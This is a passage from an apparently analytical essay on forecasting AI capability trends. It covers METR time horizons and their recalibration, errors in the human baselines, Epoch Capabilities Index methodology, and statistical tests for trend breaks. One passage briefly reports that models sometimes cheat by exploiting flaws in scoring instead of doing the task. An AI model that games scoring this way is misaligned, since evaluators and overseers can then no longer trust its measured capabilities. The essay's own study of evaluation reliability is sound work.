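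The table shows how other choices would have changed the figure for Opus 4.6. The rows for the 8-hour cap and failed attempts use percentages for recent models in general, and the shared-slope figure is worked back from METR's noise-adjusted result.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| First published figure | about 14.5 hours |
| Corrected figure | 12 hours |
| Failed human attempts taken into account | about 15 to 18 hours |
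| Human times capped at 8 hours | about 10 to 11 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8.4 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours |

All of these figures are within the published interval, though the last is at its edge, and most are below 12 hours. The shared slope deserves particular weight because it best predicted results on left-out task families in METR's comparison, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. With 8.4 hours in place of 12, the surprise would have been about 0.4 doublings, again taking Opus 4.5 at five hours.

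### Repeated runs, software and cheating

A model's answers vary between runs, and it is always tested with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and passes the results back to it. METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trials on a small separate set of tasks, so the score measures the model and scaffold together.

In late 2025 and early 2026, METR moved from its own evaluation system, Vivaria, to Inspect, and ran five models on the same tasks in both. The comparison in METR's announcement shows how much a score can change when the tasks stay the same.

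| Model | Horizon under Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon under Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, apparently because its scaffold suited them. The five differences imply that variation between runs and software adds a typical error of about a quarter of a doubling to each score. Five models are too few for a precise figure, but this error accounts for less than a tenth of the variance behind Opus 4.6's interval. Running the same model again on the same tasks would therefore barely narrow the interval, while testing it on new tasks would narrow it much more.

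Models also sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR uses both software and people to look for suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. They also check whether the model had a large enough budget of tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. The bootstrap treats the reviewers' decisions as fixed, so the interval does not account for their mistakes. These decisions could matter a lot for a model near the top of the suite, because a few tasks can move a horizon by most of a doubling, as the RE-Bench results show.

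### Uncertain human times

The bootstrap also treats the human time for each task as exact. METR estimated the error in these times by comparing different people's successful attempts at the same task. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the task's estimated true length. When no attempt gave a usable time, a researcher or expert estimated it, and 80% of those estimates were within a factor of four.

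According to Nguyen and Fithian, people typically made about four attempts per task, and 29% of tasks have only an expert's estimate of the time required. Estimates are much more common among the long tasks that determine a strong model's horizon. METR had measured times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

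Random errors in the listed task times inflate the horizons of models that can solve the longest tasks, because the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately ones whose times are too high. To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to the times, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a case with no noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by about 36%. The method is rough, since adding about as much noise as the data already contained had effects on the horizon ranging from nothing to an increase of 150%.

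In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons and the trend, which widened the confidence intervals around horizons by 14%. If the same widening applies on the log scale to Opus 4.6, the typical error in its horizon rises from 0.93 doublings to 1.06. For a forecaster who thinks real shifts are typically half a doubling, the best gain then falls only from 0.22 to 0.18.

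A systematic error that made all the human times too long or too short would matter far more for the level. ErnestScribbler tested how sensitive horizons are to such an error. A hypothetical error as large as the usual spread between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. There are known reasons for error in both directions. METR's human testers lacked the background knowledge of people who do the work in their own jobs, which probably makes the times too long. Counting failed attempts would make the times longer, but METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of time horizons, defends leaving them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

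### Correcting levels and correcting slopes

A systematic error of this kind leaves the doubling time unchanged. If every human time is too long by the same factor *c*, then

$$\log_2(c\,t) = \log_2(t) + \log_2(c)$$

Every model's success curve moves to the right by the same distance, and every horizon is *c* times too long. The ratios between horizons and the slope of the trend stay the same. This helps explain why the doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations while the horizons changed much more.

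An error that all models share does not affect a forecast of METR's next score, but it does affect a forecast about the real world, such as the date when AI can do a month of human work. With a seven-month doubling time, an error of 1.2 doublings moves that date by more than eight months.

The slope is less certain if the error grows with task length. METR argues in its January note that such errors should still have little effect on the doubling time, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. That range is about 13 doublings, so an error that grew to 1.2 doublings across it would change the slope by about 9%.

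The robustness of the long-run slope is weak evidence about a recent change in slope. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the note's author, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour, to Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, the horizon doubled 3.6 times. If the times were correct for the hour-long tasks but too long by a factor of 2.3 for the 12-hour ones, the real increase would be only 2.4 doublings, and measured growth over that year would be 50% too fast. The error could also run the other way. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether this had happened.

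### Which errors cancel between models

Two models tested on the same tasks share the errors in the human times, and they share part of the luck in which tasks the suite contains. They do not share the randomness of their runs, the fit between model and scaffold, or a strength like Opus 4.6's in optimisation. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the typical errors in the two scores and *ρ* is the correlation between them, the variance of the error in the gap is

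$$s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho\,s_1 s_2$$

Suppose two models' scores each have a typical error of 0.93 doublings. If the errors are uncorrelated, the gap between the scores has a typical error of 1.3 doublings. That falls to 0.93 with a correlation of 0.5 and to 0.59 with a correlation of 0.8. METR bootstraps each model separately, so its published intervals don't show how correlated the errors are. Two intervals can overlap a great deal even when one model is clearly better.

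METR says that the error in comparisons between models is only "a bit smaller" than in single scores, and sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. For example, when METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, so Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 shrank from a factor of 2.1 to 1.5 although neither model had changed.

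Agreement with other benchmarks is weaker confirmation than it might seem. METR found similar growth rates in several other fields, but a critic of its method argued in Transformer, a publication about AI, that those results share many of the same sources of error: annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models to do well on all of them. If so, a surprise on five benchmarks is not five independent pieces of evidence.

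### When a model outgrows the tasks

The error grows quickly once a model can do almost everything in the suite. METR needs tasks that the model often fails to find the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Without them, a horizon of 20 hours and one of 100 hours fit the results about equally well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

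This happened soon after the surprise over Opus 4.6. A frontier that starts at 12 hours and doubles every seven months passes 16 hours in just under three months. Forecasters had little time to collect the later scores they needed to tell whether Opus 4.6 was an outlier, a level shift or the start of faster growth.

A score can still be informative at this point, as it was for Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June. METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poorly what to measure and which information to prioritise.

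METR could not set an upper bound on Mythos 5's capabilities with these tasks. It still found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, and a small amount of further information from Anthropic also suggested one. "Consistent with" is a weak claim here because tests that cannot set an upper bound can rule out a model well below the trend but not one well above it. After this result, a forecaster could reasonably have kept the old trend as the central forecast, but had no reason to narrow the upper side of the range.

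For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on evidence from the developer. In a summary published on 1 September, METR (2026) lists its main sources: Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one of its staff, and background information about earlier models and trends. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

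Anthropic judged that the model's effect on the pace of its internal AI research was in line with current trends, and described METR's findings as consistent with that. The agreement adds some confidence, since METR examined the evidence and ran its own tests. But the two judgments share most of their data, so a forecaster who counted them as independent measurements would set the gain too high. Neither judgment gives a time horizon, so the forecaster also can't calculate a surprise in doublings to multiply by the gain.

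### Missing and late scores

METR doesn't measure every release. It prioritizes models that matter for its work on the risks of autonomous AI. When METR last updated its list, it named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. If METR skips a model that advanced the frontier, the measured frontier stays too low, and the next model it tests may appear to account for the whole advance.

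Testing several strong models creates an error in the other direction, because the frontier is the highest score among them. Suppose two models are equally capable and their scores have independent errors, each typically 0.93 doublings. The higher score will be about half a doubling too high on average. With three such models, it will be about 0.8 doublings too high. Shared errors make this effect smaller, but a record score is still more likely to be too high than too low.

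Scores can also come out long after the models do. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and METR added its horizon about 11 weeks later, on 3 February 2026. On 9 November, METR (2026) published observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 that it had made by 23 September. It called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one test and information from Anthropic.

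A forecaster should plot a score at the model's release date, even if the score was published later. Plotting Gemini 3 Pro's score at its publication date would make the model look 11 weeks less advanced relative to the trend. With a seven-month doubling time, that is an error of 0.36 doublings, which is larger than the typical error from differences between runs and software.

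## How benchmarks and their baselines are recalibrated

When models can solve most of the tasks in a suite, evaluators add harder ones, and the enlarged suite measures something slightly different. A forecast based on the old suite can then look right or wrong for reasons unrelated to AI progress. METR's move from TH1 to TH1.1 in January 2026 is a good example because METR published the old and new estimates side by side.

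### From TH1 to TH1.1

METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It also changed 53 of the tasks it kept: 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time, and 13 got both. Most of the removed or changed tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that a model could exploit. The 102 tasks that carried over unchanged make up less than half of the new suite.

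The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and five of them have measured human times, down from six. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect seems to have made little difference on this suite. When METR ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on it under both systems, no model's time horizon changed by more than three minutes.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 TH1 scores. Some of the other models were no longer available, some needed large changes to their scaffolds, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. The announcement lists both the old and new scores for seven models.

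| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | +0.10 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | +0.15 |

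Both versions rank the seven models in the same order, but the weakest and strongest are 5.7 doublings apart on TH1 and 6.5 on TH1.1. Progress across the same models therefore appears faster on TH1.1.

| Period | Doubling time on TH1 (days) | Doubling time on TH1.1 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 (spliced) |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under TH1.1, but it is the doubling time that is about 20% shorter, which makes the growth rate 26% higher. No new model contributed to the increase, since every model in TH1.1 already had a TH1 score. Over two years, the faster rate adds 1.2 doublings to a forecast.

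The trend since 2019 barely moved, partly because the GPT-4 models are near the middle of that period, where a point has little effect on the slope. They come at the start of the period since 2023, so lowering their values makes that trend much steeper.

The long-run agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and instead spliced their TH1 scores onto the TH1.1 scores of later models. If those three models' scores would also have halved on the new suite, the frontier would have doubled about 13.6 times since 2019 instead of 12.6, and the doubling time would be about 182 days, which is still a fairly small change.

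The 131-day figure is just inside TH1's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR notes that this interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so a difference of this size is more notable than the interval implies. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It considers the new suite better overall and accepts a small change in what the suite measures.

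### How a revision can look like faster progress

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the release, called the much faster estimates of AI progress the release's most relevant news. It put current growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year means doubling every 110 days, and TH1 already gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024, so the contrast was visible in the old data. TH1.1 then raised the estimate of growth since 2024 to about 17-fold a year without any new model.

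Comparing METR's old headline rate (a doubling every 196 days) with its new rate since 2024 (a doubling every 89 days) mixes two effects. About two thirds of the apparent rise, from 1.9 doublings a year to 4.1, comes from using a more recent period, and one third comes from the revision. Only the part from the more recent period could be evidence of a slope change.

### Linking two versions through shared models

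Linking uses models tested on both versions of a scale to translate scores from one to the other. In an invented example, model A scores 16 minutes on both versions, while model B scores 64 minutes on the old version and 128 on the new. In powers of two, A stays at 4 and B goes from 6 to 7. Two doublings on the old scale thus correspond to three on the new one, and the translation is

$$\text{new} = 1.5 \times \text{old} - 2$$

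A forecast of 256 minutes (2^8) on the old scale becomes 1,024 minutes (2^10) on the new one, and a doubling time of six months becomes four. If the next model scores 1,024 minutes on the new version, the forecast was exactly right. A forecaster who forgot to convert it would think the model had beaten the forecast by two doublings.

The same calculation works on METR's seven models. If *x* is the logarithm (base 2) of a TH1 horizon in minutes and *y* the logarithm of the TH1.1 horizon, the least-squares line is about

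$$y = 1.26\,x - 1.53$$

On the line that maps METR's TH1 time horizons to TH1.1, horizons below about an hour shrink and longer ones grow. One doubling on TH1 corresponds to 1.26 doublings on TH1.1, so a doubling time of 165 days becomes 165/1.26 = 131 days, the same figure METR got by fitting the new data directly. The change of scale can therefore account for the whole apparent speed-up since 2023.

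GPT-4o is a small check on the line because it is not among the seven models used to fit it. It scored 9.2 minutes on the old tasks and 5 minutes on the new suite under Inspect, where the line predicts 5.7.

The slope of 1.26 comes almost entirely from the two GPT-4 versions. With only the five models from 2025, it falls to 1.03, and the revision looks like a level shift of about 0.3 doublings. The two fits agree reasonably well for horizons of one or two hours, where there are models to compare, and diverge above that. A TH1 forecast of 16 hours becomes 33 hours with the seven-model line and 20 hours with the five-model shift.

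The main problem with being unable to rerun old models is that it becomes harder to tell whether a new benchmark version shifts scores or stretches them. Telling which requires scores on both versions from models spread across the scale. If only recent models are available, a forecaster can correct the level for today's frontier but learns little about how the historical slope should change. If the new version is meant for models stronger than any tested on the old one, the forecaster must also extrapolate the link between the two versions upward.

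Selection can also bias the link between the old and new scales. Evaluators tend to rerun models that once held the record, and those models' old scores tend to be inflated by luck. Some of that luck disappears on new tasks, so the link makes the new scale look harsher than it is. In METR's case, recent models' scores rose anyway, so the selection effect was too small to reverse the increase, but it may have hidden part of it.

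The easiest way to improve the link between two versions of a benchmark is to run both on every model available at the time of the switch. Developers withdraw old models, which then can't be tested on the new version. METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew the model, although only with the old software. Without that run, the link would have had just one GPT-4 model at its lower end.

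### TH2 and the longer tasks

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next recalibration, TH2, on 20 November 2026. It includes longer tasks and more open-ended work. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's account of the results, in which recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

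A doubling time of 3.6 months looks like another acceleration from TH1.1's 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023, but part of the difference could be a change of scale, because the two figures are based on different tasks as well as different models. The same problem affects a growth rate calculated from two scores on different versions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours on TH1.1 in February. Suppose a new model scores 40 hours on TH2 eight months later. If Opus 4.6 would also have scored 12 hours on TH2, that is 1.7 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. If it would have scored 8 hours, the doubling time is 3.4 months, and if 16 hours, 6.1 months. To attribute the growth to the models, a forecaster needs scores for Opus 4.6, or others of its generation, on both versions.

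Longer tasks also make the human baseline harder to establish. Paying several experts to spend a week or more on each task is expensive, and some of them will fail or give up. If METR estimates the times instead, errors in those estimates could again look like a change in how fast AI capabilities are growing.

Human time is no longer the natural standard for some of the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results measure quality, so there is no obvious way to convert them into minutes or add them to the old horizon trend. A forecaster who correctly predicted a 40-hour horizon on tasks with checkable answers could still learn very little about performance on the open-ended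 ones.

### How human baselines enter the scale

METR's method measures task length by how long humans take, and applies the same 50% success threshold at every length, regardless of how often humans succeed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes instead defining a model's horizon as the longest task length at which the model is more reliable than the human testers. By that measure, horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

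METR has given its human success rates little weight because the testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks. The alternative measure, which uses human success rates as its baseline, is extremely sensitive to how motivated the testers are. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports that figure for Claude Opus 4.5 with METR's testers as the baseline. The horizon falls to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks.

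The horizon is the point where the model's success curve crosses the human one. Because the two curves fall at nearly the same rate, they cross at a very shallow angle, and a small change in either moves the crossing a long way. The estimated date at which AI reaches human level changes much less, from early 2026 to late 2026, because growth is fast enough to close even a large gap within months. Still, changing one assumption about people moves a score from billions of minutes to about half an hour, so the scale is of little use for measuring how surprising a result is.

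A human baseline can also fail to fit on a scale built for models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to place groups of people on an index like Epoch's. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single number can rank both groups correctly on both kinds of test, so the post uses four skill scales. But only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, so it also has to assume part of the ordering in advance.

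### How the Epoch Capabilities Index re-estimates every score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links benchmarks to one another and doesn't use human completion times. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it as combining 41 benchmarks through the models tested on more than one of them. The statistical framework comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch wrote with researchers at Google DeepMind. The framework resembles item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

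Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score, as a share of the maximum, is

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model with an ECI of 150 has log-odds of 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37 and an expected score of 59%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same model's expected score is 72%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

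A rise of ten percentage points reflects a larger gain in capability on some benchmarks than on others. Within a single benchmark, it reflects a larger gain near the ends of the score range than in the middle, where scores change fastest as capability improves.

The computer estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from the scores, so one new result can move many estimates. Suppose Epoch adds a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, and a model with a capability of 150 scores 27% on it. The log-odds are −1, which implies a difficulty of 160. Then a model at 160 scores 62%, which implies a difficulty of about 155. The fit puts the difficulty somewhere in between and moves the capabilities of both models a little. Those changes affect the estimated difficulty of every other benchmark that the two models took, which in turn affects the estimates for other models that took those benchmarks.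 Epoch AI tells readers to expect slight shifts even in models whose own data have not changed.

The choice of units spreads changes further. The fit produces raw capabilities, which Epoch stretches so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is always at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In an invented case, their raw values are 1.0 and 3.0, and a newer model is at 3.5. The newer model's ECI is

$$130 + 20 \times \frac{3.5-1.0}{3.0-1.0} = 155$$

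Suppose a new benchmark raises the raw estimate for GPT-5 to 3.2 and leaves the other two unchanged. GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, and the newer model falls to 152.7. A model halfway between the two anchors also drops, from 140 to 139.1. Every growth rate in ECI points per year shrinks by 9%. A forecaster who looks only at the published scores might conclude that the newer model was disappointing, when in fact GPT-5 was better than previously thought.

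Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* divides most of the possible answers into five-point bands, so a couple of points can decide which forecast is right. It resolves using the latest official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch has revised its method or its set of benchmarks. If the meaning of the scores has changed, the person resolving the question may adjust them to be comparable with the old ones or declare the result ambiguous. Traders are therefore forecasting Epoch's revisions as well as AI progress.

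#### The Bayesian version

In 2026, Epoch moved the ECI to a Bayesian model, which gives a probability distribution for each AI model's capability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. The published ECI is now the mean of an AI model's distribution, with a 90% interval around it.

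The new statistical model allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and it reduces the noise near 0% and 100%, where scores have less room to vary. At an expected score of 90%, a benchmark's typical error is 60% of its error at 50%. The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no intervals because Epoch fixes them at 130 and 150 in every draw from the distribution. The other models' intervals describe their positions relative to these two, so they also include the uncertainty about how far apart the anchors are.

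The distribution that Epoch uses for scores can't produce exactly 0 or 1 (a perfect score), so Epoch first moves these scores to 0.001 and 0.999. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) reported on LessWrong that this choice matters more than it might seem.

The likely reason is in the formula for expected scores, where a score of 99.9% corresponds to log-odds of 6.9 and one of 99% to 4.6. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, the difference amounts to 11 ECI points. A model's other scores reduce this difference in the full fit, and Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. But a qualifying model's perfect scores still count, and the strongest models have the most of them. An arbitrary cutoff is therefore likely to have the largest effect at the frontier.

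#### Averages and flawed benchmarks

A simpler index averages percentage scores, and it needs an explicit restart whenever its benchmarks change. Suppose model A scores 95, 60 and 40 on three benchmarks and model B scores 97, 68 and 60. Their averages are 65 and 75. The publisher then replaces the first benchmark, which both have nearly mastered, with a harder one on which A scores 5 and B scores 25. The averages become 35 and 51. Both models appear much worse, and B's lead has grown from 10 points to 16. The ECI would instead assign the new benchmark a high difficulty, which is meant to keep both models' overall scores where they were. With a simple average, the forecaster has to link the old and new scores.

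Dropping a bad benchmark changes a scale just as adding a good one does. Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had begun auditing benchmarks. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a batch of reviews in the same publication. One benchmark was rated "Verified" and three "Flawed", while four others didn't provide enough information for a verdict. These reviews are too few to show how common flaws are, but they suggest that more revisions are coming.

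When benchmarks are removed, an unchanged ranking of models is a poor test for forecasters. A trend depends on the distances between models, which a ranking doesn't show. For example, METR's seven models kept the same order from TH1 to TH1.1, but the growth rate since 2023 rose by 26%.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Epoch describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. That ratio also depends on METR's scale. If one doubling on TH1 equals 1.26 doublings on TH1.1, a doubling now corresponds to about four ECI points.

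Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of general capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. People need such units to say that one model was a big leap and another a small step. Test scores don't provide them, since answering six questions out of ten instead of four doesn't make someone 50% better at mathematics. Ratings based on winning chances have real units, but they measure only the chance of beating an opponent. Lewis argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of each step in the ECI, as they do in IQ.

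The objection is strong when applied to claims about acceleration. If four successive models score 1, 2, 3 and 5, the last step is twice as large as the others. Relabelling the 5 as a 4 keeps the models in the same order but removes the acceleration, and data that only establish an order can't show which labels are right. Lewis also points out that developers and benchmark makers respond to each other, so the faster growth since 2024 on both the ECI and METR's chart could be a shared measurement artefact. The same caution applies to AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, on which METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, according to EconoTimes.

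The problem Lewis describes matters much less for a forecast of the next score. A forecaster who predicts an ECI of 170 needs the scale to stay the same between the forecast and the result, and the trend to be regular enough to extrapolate, but doesn't need each point to represent the same amount of intelligence. The problem becomes serious when the forecaster uses the score to predict something else, such as how much work AI will automate.

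Nguyen and Fithian show how to test part of this with data. In their method, the flexible curve *f* that replaces METR's straight line is the same for every AI model:

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = a - b\,f(\log_2 t)$$

The 50% horizon is the task length at which *f* reaches *a*/*b*, the model's ability on the difficulty scale. Where *f* rises by one unit per doubling of task length, one more unit of ability adds one doubling to the horizon. Where it rises by a quarter of a unit, the same improvement adds four doublings. A small gain in ability therefore produces a large gain in measured horizon in the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes.

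When tested on task families left out of the fitting, the method beat the baseline, METR's shared-slope curve, on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new estimates were outside METR's original 95% intervals.

METR's chart seems to avoid most of this problem by accident. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes, and rescaled the results to fit METR's axis. The points were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons were. METR's method assumes a straight line, so it smooths over the flat region and tracks ability across the whole suite. Its figures for models in that region are doubtful as minutes of human work, but the spacing between them is a fairly sensible measure of ability.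 This makes it less likely that the flat region alone explains the faster growth on METR's chart since 2024.

The accident may not repeat. Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks longer than the current 30 hours could bring new flat or steep regions. If 40-hour tasks are no harder for AI than 15-hour ones, perhaps because they consist of more steps of the same kind, horizons will jump when models reach them, but if longer tasks need some skill that models lack, horizons will stall. TH2 moves the frontier into that range, so a surprise there could come from uneven task difficulty as well as from noise or a change in the models.

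### Restating a forecast on the new scale

A forecaster should deal with a recalibration before choosing a gain, so that the change of scale does not enter the forecast as progress. The order of work is:

1. Write down the old forecast with the version of the scale, the starting score and the growth rate.
2. Find the models that have scores on both versions, leaving out the new model whose score is in question.
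3. Fit the link. If the models cover a narrow range, estimate only a shift, and treat any translation far outside that range as a guess.
4. Translate the forecast level and, if the link has a slope, the growth rate.
5. Subtract the translated forecast from the new score, in doublings or index points. This is the surprise.
6. Add the variance of the link's error to the measurement noise, and then choose the gain.

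Comparing a forecast based on one version of a benchmark with a score from another can distort the measured surprise. For example, suppose a forecaster predicted Claude Opus 4.5's score from GPT-5's TH1 score of 138 minutes, assuming a seven-month doubling time. Opus 4.5 came about three and a half months later, so the forecast would be half a doubling higher, or 195 minutes. Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes on TH1, which is 0.57 doublings above the forecast. Comparing the same forecast with its TH1.1 score of 320 minutes raises the surprise to 0.71 doublings.

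The scores of the other four models from 2025 rose by an average of 0.33 doublings between versions. Raising the forecast by that amount gives 246 minutes and reduces the surprise to 0.38 doublings. Because the four shifts vary, their average has a typical error of about 0.1 doublings. This is small compared with the noise in Opus 4.5's own score, so the adjustment adds little uncertainty here.

Starting again from GPT-5's new score of 214 minutes changes the forecast for Opus 4.5 to 303 minutes and reduces the surprise to only 0.08 doublings. The result is different because GPT-5's score rose by more than the other models' scores did. Part of its increase came from the change of scale, and part was probably a correction to its score on the old tasks, which had been too low.

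Which figure to use depends on the purpose. To judge how good the original forecast was, the forecaster should translate it with the average link, because the scale changed after the forecast but the error in GPT-5's score was there from the start. For a new forecast, the re-estimated scores are a better starting point because they use more tasks. With those scores, the trend needs very little re-anchoring for Opus 4.5.

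Forecasters should save the whole table of ECI scores on the day of the forecast. Epoch re-estimates old models' scores as new data arrive, so a forecast saved as a single number, such as 165, can't be converted to a later scale without the scores that other models had at the time.

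## Whether trend data show a single jump or faster growth

Once the old and new scores are on the same scale, a surprise can still mean that the frontier jumped once, that it now grows faster, or both. Analysts compare these possibilities by fitting different versions of one trend line to the same scores:

$$y = a + b\,t + L\,S_t + c\,(t-T)\,S_t$$

Here *y* is the frontier score on a log or index scale, *t* is the release date and *T* is the date of the suspected break. *S* is 0 before the break and 1 after it. *L* is the size of the level shift and *c* is the change in slope. Setting both *L* and *c* to zero gives a single straight line. Setting only *c* to zero gives a jump followed by growth at the old rate, and setting only *L* to zero gives a line that bends without jumping. Leaving both free is the same as fitting two independent lines.

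A jump will look like faster growth if the fit doesn't allow for one. Suppose the frontier gains one doubling per release, jumps by two extra doublings, and then continues at the old rate. An analyst who allows only a change in slope, and starts the new segment from the old line, estimates a growth rate 2.2 times the old one after two releases, 1.9 times after three and 1.3 times after ten. An estimated speed-up that shrinks with every new release is therefore a sign that the fit should have included a jump.

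### The break of 2024

The best-documented break is in the ECI. Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend and no jump to the scores of the 17 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 that set a new record on the index. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend and chose the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

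A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the comparison needs a penalty for the extra parameters. Two common measures, AIC and BIC, add different penalties to the same measure of misfit. Apart from a constant,

$$\text{AIC} = n\ln\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + 2k \qquad \text{BIC} = n\ln\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + k\ln n$$

where RSS is the sum of squared errors, *n* the number of points and *k* the number of parameters. Lower is better. Epoch's straight line has two parameters and the bent line four, including the date of the bend. With 17 points, the two extra parameters cost 4 points on AIC and 5.7 on BIC. The bend reduced the squared errors by about 42%, which was worth 9.2 points, so it won on both measures: 43.6 against 48.8 on AIC, and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC.

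That margin slightly overstates the evidence for a bend, because it counts the date as one ordinary parameter even though the fit searched over 5,000 dates, and random scatter will usually look like a bend somewhere. The same improvement would be more convincing if the date had been fixed in advance, for example from the launch of a new training method. Epoch also refitted the model to 2,000 resampled sets of records, and the bent line had the better AIC about 90% of the time and the better BIC about 80% of the time. The 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The data therefore support a speed-up much more strongly than they support a particular size or date for it.

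Epoch AI's first test could not detect a jump because it did not allow for one. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. One candidate used separate lines for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and for all other models, so it could include both a jump and a change in slope.

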